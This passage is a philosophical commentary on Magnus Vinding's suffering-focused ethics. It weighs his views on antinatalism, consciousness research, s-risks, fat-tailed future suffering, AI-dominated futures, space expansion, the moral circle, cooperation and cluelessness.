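Vinding can answer that real headaches are never certain to be mild. If one apparent headache in ten million is really a case of extreme suffering, then leaving even a single headache untreated is riskier than the drive. This justifies the drive in everyday life, but only by relying on a guess that nobody can check. It also gives the wrong reason for going, because the friend's actual headache matters only as a sign that something worse might be happening. If we stipulate that the headaches are mild, the drive's tiny risk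 still overrides all of them, so Vinding's reply makes Huemer's problem less pressing in practice without solving it in theory.

Smith explores ignoring risks below some very low level. That would permit the drive, but if a billion people each took the same risk, we should expect ten of them to cause agony. Ignoring such risks would also be a problem for Vinding, who wants people to take unlikely but terrible outcomes seriously.

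Huemer's own solution is to give the worse outcome a large but finite weight and multiply it by its probability. If agony counts as much as a billion headaches, a one in a hundred million risk of it counts as much as ten headaches, and the drive is worthwhile if it cures more than ten headaches. Vinding allows something similar when he says one can reject lexicality in theory and still think the worst suffering outweighs any amount of mild suffering that could physically exist. This finite version supports almost everything he recommends in practice, and it handles small risks better than lexicality does. Adopting it means accepting the sequence argument's conclusion, but only for amounts of discomfort that could never occur.

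### Three causes Vinding ranks lower

Vinding's practical essays are about what one more person or donation would change. He thinks some causes that seem well suited to people who want to reduce suffering do badly by this test.

Antinatalism, the view that people should not have children, is an obvious candidate cause. In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering* (2021), Vinding borrows the phrase "suspicious convergence" from Gregory Lewis, who imagines an opera lover claiming that donations to the opera are also the best way to improve human welfare. It would be a similar coincidence if discouraging births were the best way to reduce suffering for all sentient beings. The philosopher David Benatar counts the animals that people harm by destroying habitats, but Vinding objects that he leaves out the wild animals that are never born because people have taken over the land. If most of those animals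 would have had miserable lives, fewer humans could mean more suffering.

That conclusion depends on how bad wild lives are and how many farmed animals each extra person eats, and Vinding says his analysis is incomplete. He needs only the weaker claim that antinatalist campaigns are unlikely to be among the best options, and the uncertainty is enough to support it. He suggests antinatalists might do more good by making their case about wild animals.

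The Abolitionist Project is David Pearce's plan to use biotechnology to end suffering throughout the living world. Vinding shares this ideal, but in *Priorities for reducing suffering* he argues that the main obstacle is people's unwillingness to act. He thinks altruists should focus on the worst possible futures, just as a tax collector who wants revenue should focus on the rich, and he argues that futures in which the project succeeds a century early are not the worst ones. He also cites studies suggesting that people who have suffered tend to become more empathetic, which is a reason for caution about removing the capacity to suffer from humans first.

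A supporter of Pearce's project can reply that eradicating smallpox was the surest way to prevent a vast amount of it in the future, and that people might care more about suffering if they knew it was curable. Vinding admits that Pearce's hopeful vision drew him to the subject, and it influenced Tomasik too. But unlike smallpox, pain serves a function in the animals that have it. Vinding also points out that ending factory farming requires no new technology, yet most people still pay for its products. This is strong evidence that technical solutions are not enough, so his decision to keep the project as one message among several seems reasonable.

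His case against prioritizing consciousness research is less convincing. In *Why I don't prioritize consciousness research*, Vinding argues that scientists tend to make the same discoveries eventually. Someone else would have discovered general relativity without Einstein, whereas the Russian Revolution could easily have gone differently. He therefore expects efforts to change values and politics to make more of a difference. Many research centres already study consciousness, but he knows of none devoted mainly to reducing the suffering of all beings. He adds that cruel people could use a better understanding of consciousness to cause more suffering.

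The best reply comes from his own example of the small beings. If research showed that their chance of being capable of the worst suffering was 0.01 percent instead of 10 percent, the expected number capable of it would fall from 100 million to 100,000, and the million larger beings would come first. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* gives this kind of reason for studying which beings, especially nonhuman ones, have morally significant minds. Vinding agrees that the question matters but notes that most Americans already believe many insects are sentient. However, insects could be sentient without being able to suffer intensely, and someone who prioritizes extreme suffering most needs to know how intensely they can suffer. Scientists may eventually find out, but donors have to choose between insects and larger animals now.

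Vinding would rather work on increasing people's willingness to reduce suffering than on consciousness research. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this was more tractable, and thought that nonhuman consciousness was especially neglected. Vinding shows that unwillingness is a serious obstacle, but he doesn't estimate how much another year of advocacy would reduce it.

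## Acting on risks of vast future suffering

Vinding ranks several causes below preventing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. That ranking makes sense only if such suffering is reasonably likely and people alive today can make it less likely.

### Whether we underestimate very bad futures

In 1900, Germany was a colonial power where antisemitism was widespread, but few Germans would have believed that within about four decades their country would be the main aggressor in the deadliest war and commit the largest genocide in history. Vinding uses this example to argue against the hope that history bends towards justice, and we may be just as bad at foreseeing our own disasters.

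His second example is Shantideva, a Buddhist monk who wrote a guide to compassion for all sentient beings around the year 700. War and cruelty have continued in the thirteen centuries since. Vinding used to think that people only needed to hear such arguments, but years of animal advocacy made him more pessimistic.

The third example is Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore, who argued against exploiting animals before factory farming existed. Moore predicted in 1906 that his views would one day become public opinion and law. Instead, people farmed and killed animals on a far larger scale. Neither man seems to have tried to stop the problem from growing, and Vinding suspects that many activists today make the same mistake.

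These cases show that a society can become much worse within a lifetime and that good arguments, made early, may not prevent it. They don't show how likely this is, because Vinding chose cases that went badly. Someone else could point to the abolition of legal slavery, an improvement few people in 1700 would have predicted. Surprises in both directions are a reason to expect a wide range of futures, including very bad ones, and that is enough for anyone who goes by expected value to take the risk seriously.

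Vinding also argues, more generally, that intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive, so it may also be useful to competing beings in the future, even those with advanced technology. This is possible, but designers might find ways to motivate such beings without making them suffer.

The example of Shantideva is awkward for Vinding because one of his main recommendations is to promote concern for suffering. He accepts that doing so may achieve less than he once hoped, but says there may be nothing better to do.

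### A few terrible outcomes or many

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme cases make up a large share of the total. For example, the few largest wars account for a large share of all war deaths. If future suffering is distributed similarly, it may seem best to work only on the few worst possibilities.

Baumann, in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, proposes measuring this by ranking possible futures by how much suffering they contain, then calculating what share of expected suffering comes from the worst 1, 5 or 10 percent, by probability. We might say that extreme outcomes dominate if the worst 1 percent account for more than half of it, or the worst 5 percent for more than 80 percent. Another measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a tiny fraction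 of them contain nearly all of it. Baumann suggests 0.75 as a possible threshold.

He also suggests treating the amount of suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. This produces a lognormal distribution, whose spread depends on σ. A future one standard deviation worse than the median future contains about 2.7 times as much suffering when σ is 1, and about 7.4 times as much when σ is 2. Baumann gives the first two Gini coefficients below, and the other figures follow from the same distribution.

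| σ | Gini coefficient | Share held by worst 1% | Share held by worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |

With σ at 2, extreme outcomes dominate by the Gini threshold but not by the other two. Whether they dominate therefore depends partly on the measure, but much more on σ, which nobody knows. Baumann looks for guidance in wars, natural disasters and crime, and finds only moderate support for concentrating on extremes. Police forces, for example, devote a lot of their resources to the worst crimes, but not all. He recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. He adds that the worst futures may also be the hardest to influence, in which case we should work on other outcomes even if the tail is very fat.

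In *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding asks what would follow if the distribution of future suffering really were fat-tailed, and draws a comparison with tax collection. In 2007, the richest 1 percent of Americans owned 35 percent of the country's wealth, while the poorest 60 percent owned less than 5 percent. Just as a tax collector could focus less on the poor, altruists could focus less on futures that contain little suffering. But the richest 1 percent are still more than three million people, who made their money in many different ways, and the worst futures could also be numerous and varied. Similarly, just 135 words, a tiny part of the vocabulary, make up half of a well-known collection of American English text, yet 135 sources of suffering would be a lot to work on.

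A broad effort could also prevent more suffering than a narrow one. Suppose the worst 3 percent of sources account for 60 percent of all expected suffering. Cutting suffering from those sources by 1 percent would remove 0.6 percent of the total. If the same money could instead cut suffering from every source by 0.8 percent, the broad effort would prevent more. But if the worst sources accounted for 95 percent, the narrow effort would remove 0.95 percent of the total, more than the broad one.

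Vinding thinks broad work might be this effective because some actions, such as making people more willing to prevent suffering, work against many sources at once, and because most sources may have a few easy remedies that nobody has tried. He also thinks we know too little to pick the worst sources, some of which nobody may have thought of yet. People also tend to treat their favourite hypothesis as certain. If we give three explanations probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, we tend to act as if the first were true, although the other two together are just as likely.

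Ignorance is the stronger of the two reasons. Broad work may not reach the worst sources of suffering, and its benefits depend on whether it does. If the worst futures come about because a few cruel people gain power, making the public somewhat more compassionate might do little to prevent those futures. The effects of general advocacy are also hard to measure, so a campaign that seems to cut all sources of suffering by 0.8 percent might actually cut them by 0.08 percent.

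### A future dominated by AI

Vinding applies the same caution to artificial intelligence in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022), a post that is not in the book. He had the impression that some altruists moved too quickly from expecting AI to dominate the future to one plan, technical safety research aimed at a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems become vastly more capable within a short time.

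He points out that AI could come to dominate gradually, over decades or even centuries. Even if progress were fast, many systems might advance together, much as a whole economy grows, instead of one system pulling far ahead. Besides designing or regulating AI systems, people who want to influence the result can build a movement, save money until they know more, or improve the values, institutions and diplomatic relations that will affect how people use AI.

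One reason to concentrate on a single dominant system, even if it is unlikely to arise, is that influencing it would influence everything. Vinding answers that we would have to guess which system would win. Laws and social norms can also affect many systems at once. The stakes are not necessarily lower if development is slow, because a slow process could also end with one set of values in control for a very long time.

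So expecting AI to dominate doesn't by itself make fast-takeoff research the best choice. Vinding doesn't call such research a poor choice, but he did think that imminent or sudden change was quite unlikely, citing trends in computer hardware and economic growth. He wrote this less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rapid progress since then counts against his view. Timing matters for his advice because movements and institutions take a long time to build. Someone who expects AI to transform society within a few years has a stronger reason to work on the systems that companies are building now.

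### Whether humanity would cause or prevent suffering

Discussions of s-risks usually concern how much suffering humanity might cause. In a joint essay, Vinding and Baumann argue that humanity might also prevent a great deal, for example by settling parts of space that a crueller alien civilisation would otherwise take. They call the distribution of humanity's possible effects "double-tailed" because it includes extremes in both directions. They compare this to people's effects on animals. The average person probably adds to animal suffering by eating meat, while some advocates greatly reduce it.

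This complicates the question of human extinction. If humanity survives and spreads, it might keep worse civilisations out, but it might also cause s-risks of its own. Better values and more cooperation would help in both cases, so Vinding and Baumann tentatively conclude that it is safest to focus on improving the quality of the future.

They support this with an estimate by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. He calculates that, in expectation, other civilisations would already have colonised 95 percent of the universe within our reach by the time one from Earth arrived. If we didn't colonise the remaining 5 percent, others would eventually take about 70 percent of it, and the rest would stay empty. Humanity would therefore be replacing aliens in about 3.5 percent of the reachable universe and filling about 1.5 percent that would otherwise have been empty.

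Simple algebra shows why quality looks like the safer aim. Let *h* be the suffering humanity would cause in each percent of the reachable universe, and *a* the suffering aliens would cause there. Suffering in the disputed 5 percent is 5*h* if humanity expands and 3.5*a* if it doesn't. For someone who counts only suffering, human expansion is therefore an improvement only if *h* is less than 70 percent of *a*. Nobody knows what *a* is, so nobody can say whether expansion would help. But reducing *h* helps whatever *a* is, provided humanity expands.

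The argument assumes that interstellar colonisation is feasible, that other civilisations will attempt it, and that we can't tell whether we would behave better than they would. Finnveden's estimate also relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favours theories in which more observers like us exist. Vinding and Baumann themselves call the assumptions speculative.

If humanity is alone, the two aims are closer in importance. A classical utilitarian who expects a happy future would then care enormously about whether humanity survives to create it, although improving its quality would still be worthwhile. Expansion also isn't neutral just because we don't know how we compare with aliens. If *h* and *a* are equal, expansion adds 1.5*a* of suffering because humanity would fill places that would otherwise stay empty, so someone who counts only suffering would still have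 a reason to oppose it. The case for working on quality instead has to rest partly on cooperation with the many people who want humanity to survive and spread.

### How wider concern could backfire

Vinding considers widening humanity's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take seriously, among the most urgent tasks, but he also thinks it could increase suffering. He quotes Tomasik, who points out that people who care about wild animals usually want to preserve their habitats, which also preserves the suffering there. Similarly, people who came to care about digital minds might try to create as many happy ones as possible and end up creating miserable ones too.

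Many moral views favour larger populations of the beings they include, as long as those beings have enough happiness. Vinding imagines 10³⁰ beings who each live for a hundred years, under a rule that permits one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. The rule would allow more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. Even if it demanded 10¹⁵ times as much happiness for each day of suffering, it would still allow more than ten trillion years. So beings might suffer less in total if they were left outside the moral circle, because fewer people would try to bring them into existence.

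This is a real danger when people create beings for those beings' own sake, but much less so when they create them because they are useful. Farmers breed billions of chickens for meat and eggs, and indifference to chickens hasn't kept the numbers down. If digital minds that can suffer are profitable, companies could likewise create vast numbers of them whether or not anyone cares about them, and nobody would protect those minds if everyone left them out of the moral circle.

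Vinding agrees that widening the moral circle is probably beneficial overall, but he considers it less reliable than promoting concern for suffering and thinks it best to do both. People who took suffering more seriously but cared only about humans would ignore most of its victims, and people who cared about all beings could still accept an enormous amount of torment in exchange for happiness.

### Cooperating with people who disagree

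People who prioritize suffering are a small group, so they depend on others to achieve most of what they want. Vinding urges them to be decent to people with different values and to look for compromises. Two groups that fight over everything may each end up with very little, whereas a compromise might give each, say, 80 percent of what it wants. A group with little power will often get less than that, but it would probably get even less by fighting.

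His other main reason is specific to s-risks. He thinks the most worrying ones probably involve agents who cause harm deliberately, usually because of conflict or hatred. Altruists who needlessly provoke others may make enemies who cause more suffering precisely because the altruists want to prevent it.

Cooperation is difficult because moral disagreement makes people angry. Vinding cites a 2016 study of ten cultures, eight of them small-scale societies, in which people judged harmful acts committed under various circumstances. None of the cultures excused an act because the person sincerely held a different moral belief. On average, people judged such acts even more harshly than intentional harm. The belief in the study was that hitting a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy, so people may be more forgiving of disagreements over future populations. Vinding says it is unclear how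 far the result extends.

He also argues that preventing the worst futures is a more popular aim than many altruists assume. In a study by Caviola and colleagues, Americans generally preferred a civilisation of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but on average they preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Vinding infers that a government representing these views would prioritise preventing a huge miserable population over creating a huge happy one.

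The study included no population above ten billion, and worries about overcrowding may have affected the answers, even though the researchers told participants there would be no shortage of resources. The answers suggest that few people would object to work on s-risks, but because expressing a preference in a survey requires no sacrifice, they don't show that people would make sacrifices for that work.

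### Choosing a strategy without knowing the outcome

Vinding argues that we can be very uncertain about the future and still know something about good strategy. He compares this to chess, where players can't predict how a game will go but know that it is usually a mistake to give up pieces for nothing. He recommends three approaches that he expects to help in many possible futures: building a healthy movement with more knowledge and resources, promoting concern for suffering, and making society more cooperative.

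He grants that uncertainty grows when we try to help all sentient beings over a vast timespan. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has watched even one long-term future play out, whereas chess players have learned their rules of thumb from countless finished games. The three strategies are sensible, but confidence in them has to come from general reasoning and from experience over much shorter periods.

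Partly for this reason, Vinding wants altruists to do more research before they act. He suggests spending a year each on values, causes and ways of helping, for a total of three years, or 7.5 percent of a forty-year career. One new consideration can reverse a conclusion. For example, the possibility of alien civilisations does this for someone who had assumed that human expansion could only add suffering.

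His doubts about speculative expected value calculations apply here too, and he adds that people are good at finding excuses for what they already want to do. He therefore recommends a strong presumption in favour of honesty and ordinary moral rules, even for utilitarians. Someone who calculates that a fraud would reduce s-risks has most likely made a mistake in the calculation.

A more radical worry is that we have no idea whether any action makes the long-term future better or worse. Vinding doubts this, but he considered its implications in two posts in 2025. In the second, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale. The general could stop them at once but can't predict the long-term consequences. Vinding thinks a compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. He likewise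 considers it more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from death in boiling water than to save 10, even if we can't know the total effect on suffering. He describes virtue as a safety net for when other moral views give no guidance.

The earlier post offers a reply for people who judge acts only by their consequences. They might give 95 percent weight to the view that all consequences count and 5 percent to the view that only those we can realistically assess count. If the first view gives no guidance, Vinding argues, the second can decide, however little weight it has. But this still requires deciding which consequences we can realistically assess. A campaign that makes meat more expensive might spare farmed animals within ten years but increase wild animal suffering over the next hundred as pasture returns to the wild. Whether the second view favours the campaign might therefore depend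 on how far ahead we think we can assess.

*The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives a simpler reply. If we know nothing about an action's distant effects, they give us no reason for or against it, so we can decide based on the effects we can foresee. This works when we are completely ignorant, but less well when we have definite reasons on both sides and can't weigh them against each other, as with human expansion into space.

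All three replies explain why someone should still stop torture or support a charity with a good record. But they give little support to prioritizing s-risks, which depends on our ability to influence the distant future in a predictable direction. Vinding avoids this problem by rejecting complete cluelessness. Someone who accepts complete cluelessness would have good reason to turn to suffering that people can see and reduce now. Tomasik already devotes at least 40 percent of his resources to reducing suffering in the short term.
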